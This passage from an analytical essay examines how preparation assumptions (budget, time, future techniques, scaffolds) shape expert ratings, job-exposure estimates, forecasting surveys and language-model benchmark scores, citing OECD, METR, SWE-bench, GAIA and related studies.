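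Suppose that a panel rates AI at date $t_1$ with budget $B_1$, and another panel rates it at a later date $t_2$ with a larger budget $B_2$. If both panels estimate $R$ correctly, the difference between their ratings has two parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
R(t_2, B_2, H, S) - R(t_1, B_1, H, S) = {} & [R(t_2, B_1, H, S) - R(t_1, B_1, H, S)] \\
& + [R(t_2, B_2, H, S) - R(t_2, B_1, H, S)]
\end{aligned}
$$

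The first bracket is the progress in AI at a constant budget, and the second is the effect of the extra money. Neither can be negative, so a larger budget can make progress look faster than it was. For example, if the rating rises from 60% to 85%, but the later panel would have given 75% at the old budget, then 15 points come from progress in AI and 10 from the larger budget. An assessor can separate the two effects only by asking the later panel for ratings at both budgets, or by keeping the budget constant from the start.

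The OECD's literacy comparison between 2016 and 2021 doesn't have this problem, because both panels assumed USD 1 million. The numeracy results for 2021–22 do have it, because they combine 11 experts who assumed USD 1 million with four specialists who assumed a commercial project. The effect was probably small. The 11 experts with the smaller budget gave AI a score 12 points higher than the specialists did on Level 2 questions, and only somewhat lower scores on the others.

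### Whether expected progress counts

By September 2022, the scope was clear to the four specialists and the budget was larger, but their ratings still differed. This time the disagreement came from the year of preparation. Research on mathematical reasoning had moved quickly since the first round, with several new language models fine-tuned for quantitative problems, including Google's Minerva. Large AI laboratories were also working on systems that process both images and text. The specialists agreed that AI could not yet solve the numeracy test but soon would.

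According to the OECD's results chapter, the three specialists who gave middle to high ratings thought an engineering project would probably succeed in less than a year. The specialist who gave the lowest ratings rated AI as it was at the time.

The higher ratings have two possible explanations. A specialist might have thought that a team could adapt published techniques, like those behind Minerva, to the test within a year. The OECD's rule allows this. If that was the reasoning, the specialist with the lowest ratings departed from the rule by leaving out the preparation. Alternatively, a specialist might have expected other researchers to publish better techniques during the year. The rule excludes those because it covers only techniques current on the date of the rating.

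The results chapter mostly fits the first explanation, since it refers to recent advances and an engineering effort. The methodology chapter fits the second, since it reports that some specialists expected AI's numeracy capabilities to improve during the preparation period. A rating of 75% doesn't show which explanation applies. But if the rating assumes research that nobody has done yet, it is partly a forecast rather than a rating of current capability.

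GPT-4, for example, came out in March 2023, about six months after the specialists gave their ratings. A real team that started work in September 2022 would probably have switched to the new model. But for a rating dated September 2022, any gain from the switch would be part of the leak.

### How much progress fits into a year

The size of the leak depends on how fast AI is improving. METR, an organization that tests AI models, tracks this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model succeeds at half the time. To measure it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 software and AI research tasks that take people from a few seconds to many hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, estimated times for the rest, and ran AI models on the same tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a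 time horizon of about 110 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By 2026, the doubling time on METR's tasks had fallen to about 3.6 months. If $D$ is the doubling time in months and $c$ is the number of months of future progress that an expert counts, the time horizon grows during those months by a factor of

$$g = 2^{c/D}$$

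For a full year, $c$ is 12, so $g$ is $2^{12/7}$, or about 3.3, with a doubling time of seven months, and $2^{12/3.6}$, or about 10, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. If a model can handle one-hour tasks, an expert who includes a year of expected progress would therefore credit it with tasks of more than three hours at the slower pace and about ten hours at the faster one. The slower pace is the better guide to the 2022 ratings, and the faster one to how a panel using the same rule today would rate models.

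A rough calculation shows what this could do to a rating. Kwa and colleagues model a system's chance of success as

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log \ell)\big)$$

where $h$ is the model's time horizon, $\ell$ is the length of the task and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. They also found that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about five times shorter than their time horizon. This means that when the time horizon grows fivefold, the odds of success on a given task rise from 1:1 to 4:1.

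| Chance of success now | After a year, doubling every 7 months | After a year, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 65% |
| 50% | 74% | 88% |

The OECD's main results exclude "Maybe" answers (50%) and count 75% as a Yes, meaning that AI can solve the question. If an expert's confidence matches the model's chance of success, counting a year of future progress can turn a "Maybe" into a Yes.

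These numbers come from tasks very unlike the questions on an adult skills test, though the fast pace is not limited to software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times of two to six months for science questions and mathematics contests. A bigger problem is that the formula treats every tenfold increase in task length as equally difficult. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The percentages in the table are therefore only illustrative.

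The doubling time is also an estimate. METR (2026) noted that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included, and that it had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks. But *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% error in the 3.6 months would put the yearly factor between about 8 and 13, which is still a large leak.

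### Freezing the techniques or shortening the year

Future progress can enter the rating because the year can limit two things, how long the team may work and how long new techniques may keep arriving. An assessor can separate them by giving the team twelve months but allowing only techniques that existed on the date of the rating. In the formula, $c$ is then zero, so $g = 2^0 = 1$ and no future progress enters the rating, however fast the field is moving.

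The OECD instead proposed shortening the time frame in the instructions. This reduces the leak but doesn't remove it, as the table shows.

| Preparation period | Growth if the time horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |

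At the faster pace, AI progresses about as much in six months as it did in a year at the slower one, so the OECD would have to keep shortening the period as AI research speeds up. To keep the growth below 10%, it would have to limit the period to about a month at the slower pace and two weeks at the faster one.

Such a short period would also defeat the purpose of allowing preparation. In the invented example of the form reader, six months of training raised the score from 65% to 85%. An assessor who allowed only two weeks would miss that improvement, although it needs no new technique. Freezing the techniques instead of shortening the year removes the forecast but still counts ordinary engineering.

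Freezing published knowledge on the first day makes the experts' task harder, because they have to imagine a team that ignores everything published afterwards, which no real team would do. They also need to know whether the team may train a larger model using a known method. This would hardly matter with USD 1 million, but a company with the budget of a major commercial project might gain a lot from it. That gain would count as preparation because the method already exists, so the rating can still legitimately include some of the coming year's progress if the budget is large.

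A later OECD study asked experts whether AI could carry out tasks from various occupations. According to Baret and colleagues, the instructions allowed any amount of development work that used established techniques. This makes the boundary between engineering and research clearer but removes the limits on time and money. A high rating could refer to a system that would take a month to build or one that would take ten years, so the rating is less useful to a government planning its schools.

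Even if the techniques were frozen, experts could still include the progress they expect in their separate predictions for 2026. If an expert also includes it in the current rating, the predicted improvement between the two dates will look too small.

An assessor may sometimes have good reason to combine observations with forecasts. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met if the company either observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Including expectations makes sense because a company that waits until it has observed a dangerous change may act too late. The policy also states that expectations count, whereas readers of the OECD's numeracy ratings cannot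 tell which ratings include a forecast.

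## How job studies and forecasting surveys count systems not yet built

One of the most widely quoted estimates of AI's effect on jobs comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI and two other institutions. The study used O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks workers do in each occupation. It estimated that language models could speed up about half of all work tasks in the United States. For at least two-thirds of those tasks, the speedup depends on software that did not exist when the estimate came out.

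The study calls a task "exposed" if a language model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time a worker needs for it without lowering the quality. This standard is weaker than the OECD's, under which AI must be able to answer a test question by itself. If a lawyer can draft a letter in 20 minutes with a model instead of 50 without one, the task is exposed, even though the lawyer is still doing it.

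### Software that is easy to imagine

Human raters and GPT-4 gave each task one of four labels:

- E0 means that a model would not halve the time.
- E1 means that a worker could halve the time using only the model, through a chat window such as ChatGPT.
- E2 means that the model alone may not be enough, but it is "easy to imagine" additional software that would halve the time.
- E3 means that the worker would also need a system that handles images. The study counts these tasks as E2 in its results.

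The raters had to assume a model that could take in only 2,000 words and had no information about the past year. Summarizing a longer document or looking up recent news therefore required extra software and fell under E2. E2 software also included programs that suggest live replies to customer service staff and programs that grade student essays.

The definition of E2 sets no budget or deadline. The rating depends on how easily a rater can think of the software, which may have little to do with how hard it is to build. In the raters' instructions, booking a restaurant table is E2 because someone could connect a model to an existing booking service. Negotiating contracts is also E2, because each side could write down its position and a model could then resolve the dispute. A programmer might finish the booking tool in a few days, while the negotiation tool would work only if many people agreed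 to change how they negotiate. An expert following the OECD's rule would have had to judge whether one year and USD 1 million were enough for each tool.

The scope is also narrower than in the OECD's follow-up study, because each task can have its own software and no single system has to handle everything a lawyer or teacher does.

Eloundou and colleagues summarize the labels in three measures. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the shares of tasks with each label, then

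$$\alpha = E_1, \qquad \beta = E_1 + 0.5\,E_2, \qquad \zeta = E_1 + E_2$$

| Measure | Credit for software not yet built | Human raters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | None | 15% | 14% |
| $\beta$ | Half | 31% | 35% |
| $\zeta$ | Full | 47% | 56% |

The "about half" figure in the headlines is $\zeta$. $\beta$ gives E2 tasks half credit to allow for the extra investment that new software requires, but every E2 task gets the same credit, however much its software would cost.

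The choice of measure matters even more when the study counts workers instead of tasks. Its best-known figure, that 19% of workers have jobs in which at least half of the tasks are exposed, uses $\beta$. Based on the human ratings, the share is 3% with $\alpha$ and 49% with $\zeta$. Giving full credit for unbuilt software therefore triples the share of exposed tasks but multiplies the share of exposed workers by about 16.

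All of these figures, including the 15%, are judgments, because nobody timed workers with and without a model. The human raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether the label should be E1 for 81% of tasks. But two raters who gave that label to 15% and 14% of tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time, because most tasks wouldn't get it. The human raters and GPT-4 agreed 82% of the time on whether a task was exposed at all (E1 or E2), compared with about 50% by chance. They were fairly consistent about which tasks a model could help with, but much less consistent about whether the help required new software.

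### How 2026 studies redrew the labels

Researchers and policymakers still use the 2023 scores. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) trace their use in later studies of employment in *AI Exposure Scores*, and warn that the scores describe what a model could do in early 2023. AI companies have since built much of the E2 software into their products. A current chatbot can read long documents and search the web without help from the user's employer.

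*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) therefore rewrote the definitions of E1 and E2. E1 now assumes an AI agent that can plan several steps, browse the web and use ordinary office software with the worker's own login. E2 now covers tasks that require deeper access, such as to a company's internal databases, or software that monitors something over a long period. Collecting prices from public websites into a spreadsheet would have been E2 in 2023 and is E1 under the new definitions.

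The researchers had language models apply these definitions to 18,796 combinations of occupation and task, using news articles and research abstracts as evidence. Fewer tasks received E2 or E3 than in 2023, as one would expect, but more received E0, even though AI had improved. The researchers' explanation is that a model given evidence, including facts about the workplace, is less likely to invent time savings.

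A larger study, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), used seven models and found the same shift away from E2. GPT-4 had labeled 41% of tasks E2 or E3 in 2023, while the newer models gave only 12% to 24% of tasks those labels. Six of the seven also used E1 more often than GPT-4 had.

They then replaced the fixed half credit with a weight $\delta$ that can range from 0 to 1. An occupation's exposure is the share of working time spent on E1 tasks, plus $\delta$ times the share spent on E2 and E3 tasks. The table shows how many US workers are in occupations with exposure above 0.5.

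| Credit for software not yet built ($\delta$) | 2023 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The numbers change so much because of the cutoff at 0.5. For example, if workers in an occupation spend 30% of their time on E1 tasks and 50% on E2 tasks, its exposure is $0.3 + 0.5\,\delta$. Exposure is 0.425 when $\delta$ is 0.25 and 0.55 when $\delta$ is 0.5, so the small increase in credit moves the occupation past the cutoff and adds all its workers to the count.

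The 2026 labels give two and a half times as many exposed workers as the 2023 labels when unbuilt software gets no credit, but about a third fewer when it gets full credit. At the usual half credit, the two totals are almost the same, which hides these differences. The comparison doesn't isolate progress in AI, because the definitions, the models that applied them and the evidence all changed between the two sets of labels.

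Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can determine the right value of $\delta$, since it expresses how much unrealized potential should count. This is true of the weight as they define it, but much of the difficulty comes from not specifying a preparation budget. If an assessor allowed, say, six months and USD 500,000 for each task, software costs would be evidence about which E2 tasks qualify, and each task would count fully or not at all. The assessor would still have to choose the budget, but readers would know what it was.

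The same definition can produce very different results. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) cites a study by Yin and colleagues in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 applied the 2023 definitions to the same tasks. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, depending on the model. The tasks and the state of AI were the same for all three models, so the gap is hard to attribute to either.

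Other recent studies exclude software that does not yet exist or specify more precisely what kind of preparation they assume. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) counts a task in a job posting as exposed only if current generative AI tools could substantially shorten it. In its sample of 9.4 million US postings, average exposure fell during 2023 because employers changed which jobs they advertised and what those jobs involved, not because AI became less capable.

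Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink instead ask which tasks AI could learn through reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries a task repeatedly and receives a score for each attempt. Language models rated each task from 1 to 10 on eight features, such as whether a computer can check the result and whether engineers can cheaply simulate the work. If $\bar{S}$ is the average of the eight ratings, the task's score is

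$$\frac{\bar{S} - 1}{9} \times 100$$

The 44% of tasks that require a body score zero. Data entry keyers have the highest average score of any occupation, at 76. Power plant operators also score high, although the 2023 study gave them low exposure. They write little, but their work is largely monitoring and control, which engineers can simulate and check.

This index counts a known technique, and some of its ratings concern the effort of applying it, so it is more informative about preparation than the "easy to imagine" criterion. However, a score of 76 does not mean that AI could learn 76% of the job, and the index does not estimate the cost of training.

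### Feasible within a year

Forecasting surveys that ask when AI will be able to do something have to define "able". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the fall of 2023 and asked when 39 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a hit song, would become feasible. A task counts as "feasible" if at least one of the richest labs could build a system for it within a year of deciding to. The survey told respondents to ignore whether a lab would decide to.

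Like the OECD's rule, this definition allows about a year of preparation for a system that nobody has built. But the budget is whatever one of the richest labs can afford, which grows as the industry does. A task could therefore become feasible because labs have more money, without any new technique. The definition also doesn't restrict the lab to techniques that exist when the year begins, so a respondent can count discoveries the lab would make during the year.

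Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used a different definition in a survey begun in 2019. They asked 296 researchers when milestones would be "achieved and made public", because this makes it easier to tell later whether a forecast came true. The drawback is that respondents also have to predict whether anyone will choose to do the work. A forecaster who thinks a lab could easily build a laundry-folding robot, but that none wants to, should give an early date for feasibility and a late one for achievement.

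A task cannot be achieved before it is feasible. Zhang and colleagues relied on this when they compared their 2019 results with a 2016 survey that had asked about feasibility. Their stricter wording might explain later dates but not earlier ones, so an earlier date must reflect a change in expectations. The 2019 respondents gave earlier dates for 13 of the 18 milestones that both surveys included. For example, the date by which AI had an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. The evidence for most individual changes is weak, however, because each milestone received only about 36 forecasts.

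Neither survey randomly gave "feasible" to some respondents and "achieved" to others, so the comparison doesn't measure how much this wording matters. Grace and colleagues did measure two other effects:

- They asked some respondents for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and the answers averaged out to 17 years from the survey. They asked others for the probability that it would happen within a given number of years, and those answers implied 34 years.
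- When the question was about every task, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it was about every occupation, the date was 2116.

Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the gap of almost 70 years in the second comparison is surprising. The questions also differed in other ways, such as whether respondents first considered specific jobs like truck driver and surgeon. Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents may also have thought employers needed to have adopted the technology, although both questions told them to consider only feasibility. If so, experts may not follow a rule even when it is clearly written.

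### Why a feasibility date is hard to refute

Suppose a researcher predicts that a task will be feasible by 2020, and by 2022 nobody has done it. The prediction could still be right if no lab tried. As with the OECD's imagined systems, a failed attempt would not refute it either, since a richer lab might have succeeded. To refute the prediction, one of the best-resourced labs would have to try seriously for a year, fail, and make the failure public.

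In the video game *Angry Birds*, players knock down towers with a catapult. In 2016, researchers gave an even chance that by mid-2020 it would be feasible for AI to beat the best human players on new levels. AI had still not done so when Zhang and colleagues published their results in 2022. Zhang and colleagues thought it might be feasible but that no large organization had put effort into it, because most winners of the annual AI competition came from university labs. The competition's organizers thought that current techniques were unsuited to the game. The lack of an AI that could beat the best players is consistent with both explanations.

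Success is much more informative, because if a lab completes a task on a given date, the task was feasible by then at the latest. The 2016 respondents gave AI even odds of outperforming professional game testers on all Atari games by late 2033. In March 2020, Google's DeepMind published Agent57, a system that met this milestone according to Zhang and colleagues. AI beat top players at Texas hold 'em poker in 2019, about two years before the forecast date.

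The public record can therefore show that feasibility dates were too late, but rarely that they were too early, which makes it difficult to score the forecasters fairly. The 2016 forecasts implied that about four milestones would be met by the start of 2022, and only two were. If the survey had asked when milestones would be achieved, this would be slight evidence of optimism, though well within the statistical margin. But it asked when they would be feasible, and it may be that no lab attempted the other two.

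Among the forecasts that AI successes have shown to be wrong, the largest error so far may be in mathematics. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing open problems within 27 years, or by about 2050, the longest wait for any of the 39 tasks. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered USD 1 million each.

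On September 8, 2026, about three years after the survey, OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects who deserves credit, and could affect the forecast if the milestone requires AI to find the main idea without human help.

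An even chance by 2050 leaves some chance of success by 2026, so a single early solution doesn't prove that the forecast was unreasonable. It does show that solving the problem was feasible by 2026, 24 years earlier. Under the survey's definition, it was arguably feasible by October 2025, because OpenAI, one of the best-resourced labs, was then less than a year away from solving the problem and so "could" already solve it within a year. This reading counts everything OpenAI invented in the meantime. Under the OECD's rule, which counts only current techniques, the solution would show what was possible in October 2025 only if the techniques behind it were already available then.

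### Estimates with and without a price

In November 2025, the consultancy McKinsey estimated in *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar et al., 2025) that "currently demonstrated technologies" could in theory automate 57% of US work hours, with software agents accounting for 44 percentage points and robots for 13. The total is only coincidentally close to the 56% of tasks that GPT-4 rated as exposed in 2023. McKinsey estimates how many hours of work machines could take over, while the earlier study counts tasks that a worker could do in half the time.

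McKinsey calculated its figure by comparing what existing technologies can do with the skill level each kind of work requires. It counted technologies that researchers have demonstrated only in a lab as existing. It treated development time and implementation cost as factors that affect when companies will adopt a technology, but not whether the work counts as automatable. McKinsey therefore assumed that someone will do whatever engineering is needed to turn a lab demonstration into a working product, whatever the cost.

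This matters a great deal for robots, because Yee and colleagues report that an advanced humanoid robot costs USD 150,000 to 500,000 and that the price would have to fall to roughly USD 20,000 to 50,000 for large-scale use. Some of the work in the 57% could therefore be far too expensive to automate today. McKinsey says the figure is not a forecast of job losses and that adoption may take decades. The 57% is a consultancy's estimate of technical potential, and nobody has tested it by building the systems.

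Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, included the price. They studied tasks that involve looking at things, such as inspecting products for defects, and asked whether it would pay to build a computer vision system for each one. Roughly, automation pays if

$$W \cdot n > C + M \cdot n$$

where $W$ is the wages saved per year, $n$ is the number of years the system is in use, $C$ is the cost of building it and $M$ is the yearly cost of running it.

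Suppose a factory employs ten inspectors, each paid USD 50,000 a year, who spend a tenth of their time checking labels. Automating the checks would save USD 50,000 a year. If the system costs USD 200,000 to build and USD 20,000 a year to run, the factory would pay USD 300,000 over five years to save USD 250,000. A company with forty such inspectors would save USD 1 million over the same period for the same USD 300,000. Known techniques are good enough in both cases, but only the larger company has a reason to pay for the preparation.

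Svanberg and colleagues found that only 23% of the wages US businesses pay for vision tasks were for work worth automating at the costs of the time. The other 77% would count as exposed under a rule that ignores cost. This approach in effect sets each task's budget at what the employer would save, whereas the OECD allowed the same budget for every task. The result is less useful for judging the techniques themselves, because it also depends on wages and company size. It can also go out of date without any new capability, because building a system becomes cheaper.

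*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) examines the cost of building vision systems in more detail, covering more than 420 tasks from O\*NET. It describes each task by how many separate things the system must recognize and how many categories it must tell apart. One task involves 20 separate checks with two possible answers each, while identifying animals for a zoologist is a single problem with 500 possible species. The study also estimates how much of the worker's time the visual part takes, so that a vision system is not credited with the rest of the task.

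ChatGPT produced the initial estimates of these quantities, so this study also relies on a language model's judgment. But someone who knows the job can check an estimate of 20 inspections or 500 species much more easily than a judgment that some software is easy to imagine.

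## How much preparation changes a language model's score

The experts and forecasters in the studies above had to imagine what preparation would add. With language models, testers can measure some of this effect directly by giving the same model the same tasks with different prompts, tools or scaffolds. The gains range from nothing to more than 40 percentage points, and some scaffolds lower a model's score.

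### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published an early experiment of this kind. METR put together 195 tasks, such as programming puzzles, repairs to faulty servers and questions that require a web search. It first ran successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold, which let the model run commands and read the results. It then improved the scaffold while keeping the latest version of the model.

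| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI's post-training | Simple | 5% |
| June 2023 release | Simple | 30% |
| June 2023 release | More tools, and a choice between eight possible actions at each step | 38% |

Post-training is the further training a developer gives a model that has already learned to predict text, for example to make it follow instructions. METR estimates that it added 26 points (the table uses rounded scores), about as much as METR's best scaffold gained when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR's own work added another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. That work included training a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of the eight actions. Two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

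METR tentatively concluded, from limited evidence, that it is hard to further improve a model by much if its developer has already trained it well for such tasks. METR spent only a day or two adapting the version without post-training, so it may have overestimated how much OpenAI's post-training helped. It also had to fine-tune GPT-4 through OpenAI's public service, and full access to the weights might have allowed larger gains.

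The experiment also shows that a model's capability at release already reflects a lot of preparation. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 without post-training, the same 26 points would have counted as an elicitation gap.

### Compute-equivalent gain

An 8-point gain may be much harder to achieve on one test than on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It expresses an improvement as the extra training computation that would have raised the score by the same amount.

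Let $P(C)$ be the score of a model whose developer trained it as efficiently as possible with an amount of computation $C$. Let $P^*(C)$ be the score of a model with the same training computation plus the enhancement, such as a new tool. Then find the amount $C'$ for which

$$P(C') = P^*(C)$$

The compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$, where $C$ is the computation used to train the model and $C'$ is the training computation the developer would have needed to reach the same score without the enhancement. A gain of 5 means the developer would have needed five times as much, and a gain of 1 means the enhancement didn't help.

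For example, researchers made a model called Toolformer by fine-tuning an existing language model to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. Training the original model took about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had no tools and took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train. The gain is therefore at least

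$$\frac{3.1 \times 10^{23}}{1.5 \times 10^{22}} \approx 21$$

The fine-tuning took only about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. But the gain depends heavily on the task. Toolformer showed no significant improvement in translation, even though it had a translation tool.

The figure of 21 is rough because the definition compares efficiently trained models from one family, and GPT-3 comes from a different one. If a more efficient developer could have matched GPT-3 with half the computation, the lower bound would fall to about 10. The measure is also undefined when a model cannot do the task at all without the enhancement. For example, a model that only produces text cannot run a chemistry experiment no matter how long it is trained, so no $C'$ exists.

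Davidson and colleagues worked out the gains from published results rather than running their own experiments. Most of the enhancements they examined had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They cite an estimate of USD 50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4, so 1% would be USD 500,000, excluding engineers' pay, or half of the OECD's original budget.

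### Two scores for one model on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from real Python software projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and automatic tests check the result. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on it in a deliberately simple scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. The model solved about 33% of the problems. The same model solved 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use it.

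This was not a controlled experiment, so the 29 points could come from any of several differences between scaffolds. According to Pimpale and colleagues, the best scaffolds typically give a model more tools or more computation per problem, and many have separate prompts for finding the bug, writing a test and trying again. The higher score is also the best result from many competing teams, so it is a poor guide to what an average team would achieve. But the best result is the relevant one for estimating $R$, because $R$ is a maximum.

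Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores separately for low and high elicitation. They expected models to reach 90% around March 2026 with high elicitation and in January 2028 with low elicitation. A forecaster's assumption about preparation could therefore move the date by almost two years. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the two dates were only six months apart. The researchers thought this was probably because far fewer people had worked on scaffolds for Cybench. If so, the smaller gap is a poor measure of how much preparation could raise Cybench scores.

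Testers can also change scores by improving their own methods. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, the test environments and the limits on how much text a model may process. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores improved significantly when it tested key models again. Its main chart now leaves out the older results, since otherwise some of the apparent progress would have come from Epoch AI's engineering.

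### A controlled comparison on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, kept the tasks and models fixed and changed the scaffold. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2, with five models and three attempts per question. The three scaffolds were:

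- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool.
- A scaffold with three roles, in which a planner divides up the task, an actor carries out the steps and a rater reviews the progress.
- A scaffold with two phases, in which the model writes a plan without using tools and then carries it out in a fresh conversation.

The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points.

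| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, with interrupted attempts as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The last two columns differ because a technical fault interrupted many of the Claude models' attempts, mostly in the two scaffolds with planning. Excluding those attempts, Opus solved 84% of Level 2 questions in the three-role scaffold and 56% in ReAct. The gap is 28 points if the interrupted attempts would have succeeded as often as the others, and 14 points if they would all have failed. The true gap is probably in between, because the fault occurred when models fetched web pages, and questions that need many web pages may be harder.

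ReAct also had somewhat different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a full web browser instead of a search function, which may explain part of the gap. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. A scaffold that makes a model plan may help less when the model already plans on its own.

A large gap doesn't always mean that the more elaborate scaffold is better. Haiku's gap at Level 1 arose because its score fell to 23% in the two-phase scaffold. Small gaps are also weak evidence that the scaffold matters, since the best of three scores is higher than the worst even if they differ only by chance. This caution applies most to GPT-5.5, whose gaps were 4 and 6 points.

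Before the experiment, Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. Among the Claude models, this was true at Level 1 but not at Level 2, where Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap.

### Scaffolds written by stronger models

In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026), strong AI models did the preparation themselves, writing scaffolds for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks came from four benchmarks about what people in a story or a household believe and want. In a typical question, someone moves an object while another person is out of the room, and the model must say where the absent person will look for it.

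Each strong model received 195 questions with answers, 5% of the 3,900 total. It could write a scaffold, test it on these questions, look at the mistakes and revise it. The researchers then tested the finished scaffold on the full set, which the strong model had not seen.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4, a stronger model, alone | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, average of 57 AI-written scaffolds | 76.3% |
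| GPT-5.4-mini, best AI-written scaffold | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffold designed by people | 93.9% |

All 57 scaffolds improved the score. GPT-5.4-mini even gained 17 to 22 points when it wrote its own.

A strong model could easily have overfitted its scaffold to the only 195 questions it had to work from. Qian and colleagues checked for this by comparing each scaffold's best score on those questions with its score on the full set. The score on the 195 questions was only 2.1 points higher on average, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.96. The rules therefore worked on new questions from the same benchmarks. The check doesn't show whether they would work on differently written questions about people's beliefs.

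This concern is justified, because many scaffolds answered questions with ordinary code and never consulted the model. On the BigToM benchmark, code or fixed rules handled about 94% of the questions on average. One scaffold written by Claude Opus 4.7 answered every question on all four benchmarks without calling GPT-5.4-mini and scored 87.9%. That score is good evidence of what a team could build for these benchmarks, but it doesn't measure GPT-5.4-mini's capability.

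Five of the strong models also wrote scaffolds for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored much higher than GPT-5.4-mini when neither had a scaffold. The table compares the average scores before and after adding these five models' scaffolds.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50% → 89% | 49% → 92% |
| Hi-ToM | 57% → 73% | 82% → 77% |
| MMToM-QA | 41% → 70% | 75% → 84% |
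| MuMA-ToM | 47% → 71% | 98% → 96% |

Overall, Gemini gained 11 points and GPT-5.4-mini gained 26. Gemini, the stronger model, gained less because it had fewer mistakes to correct. On BigToM, where the two models started at almost the same score, they gained almost the same amount. Gemini's score fell on two benchmarks, probably because the extra rules interfered with answers it would otherwise have got right.

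### What the audit of published papers measures

Many academic papers test one model with little preparation and draw conclusions about AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. Starace cites the audit as finding a median lag of 10.85 points behind the best available model across 4,766 papers, which are the ones whose full text the auditors could retrieve. The audit's updated results give a median lag of 10.45 points across 12,668 papers.

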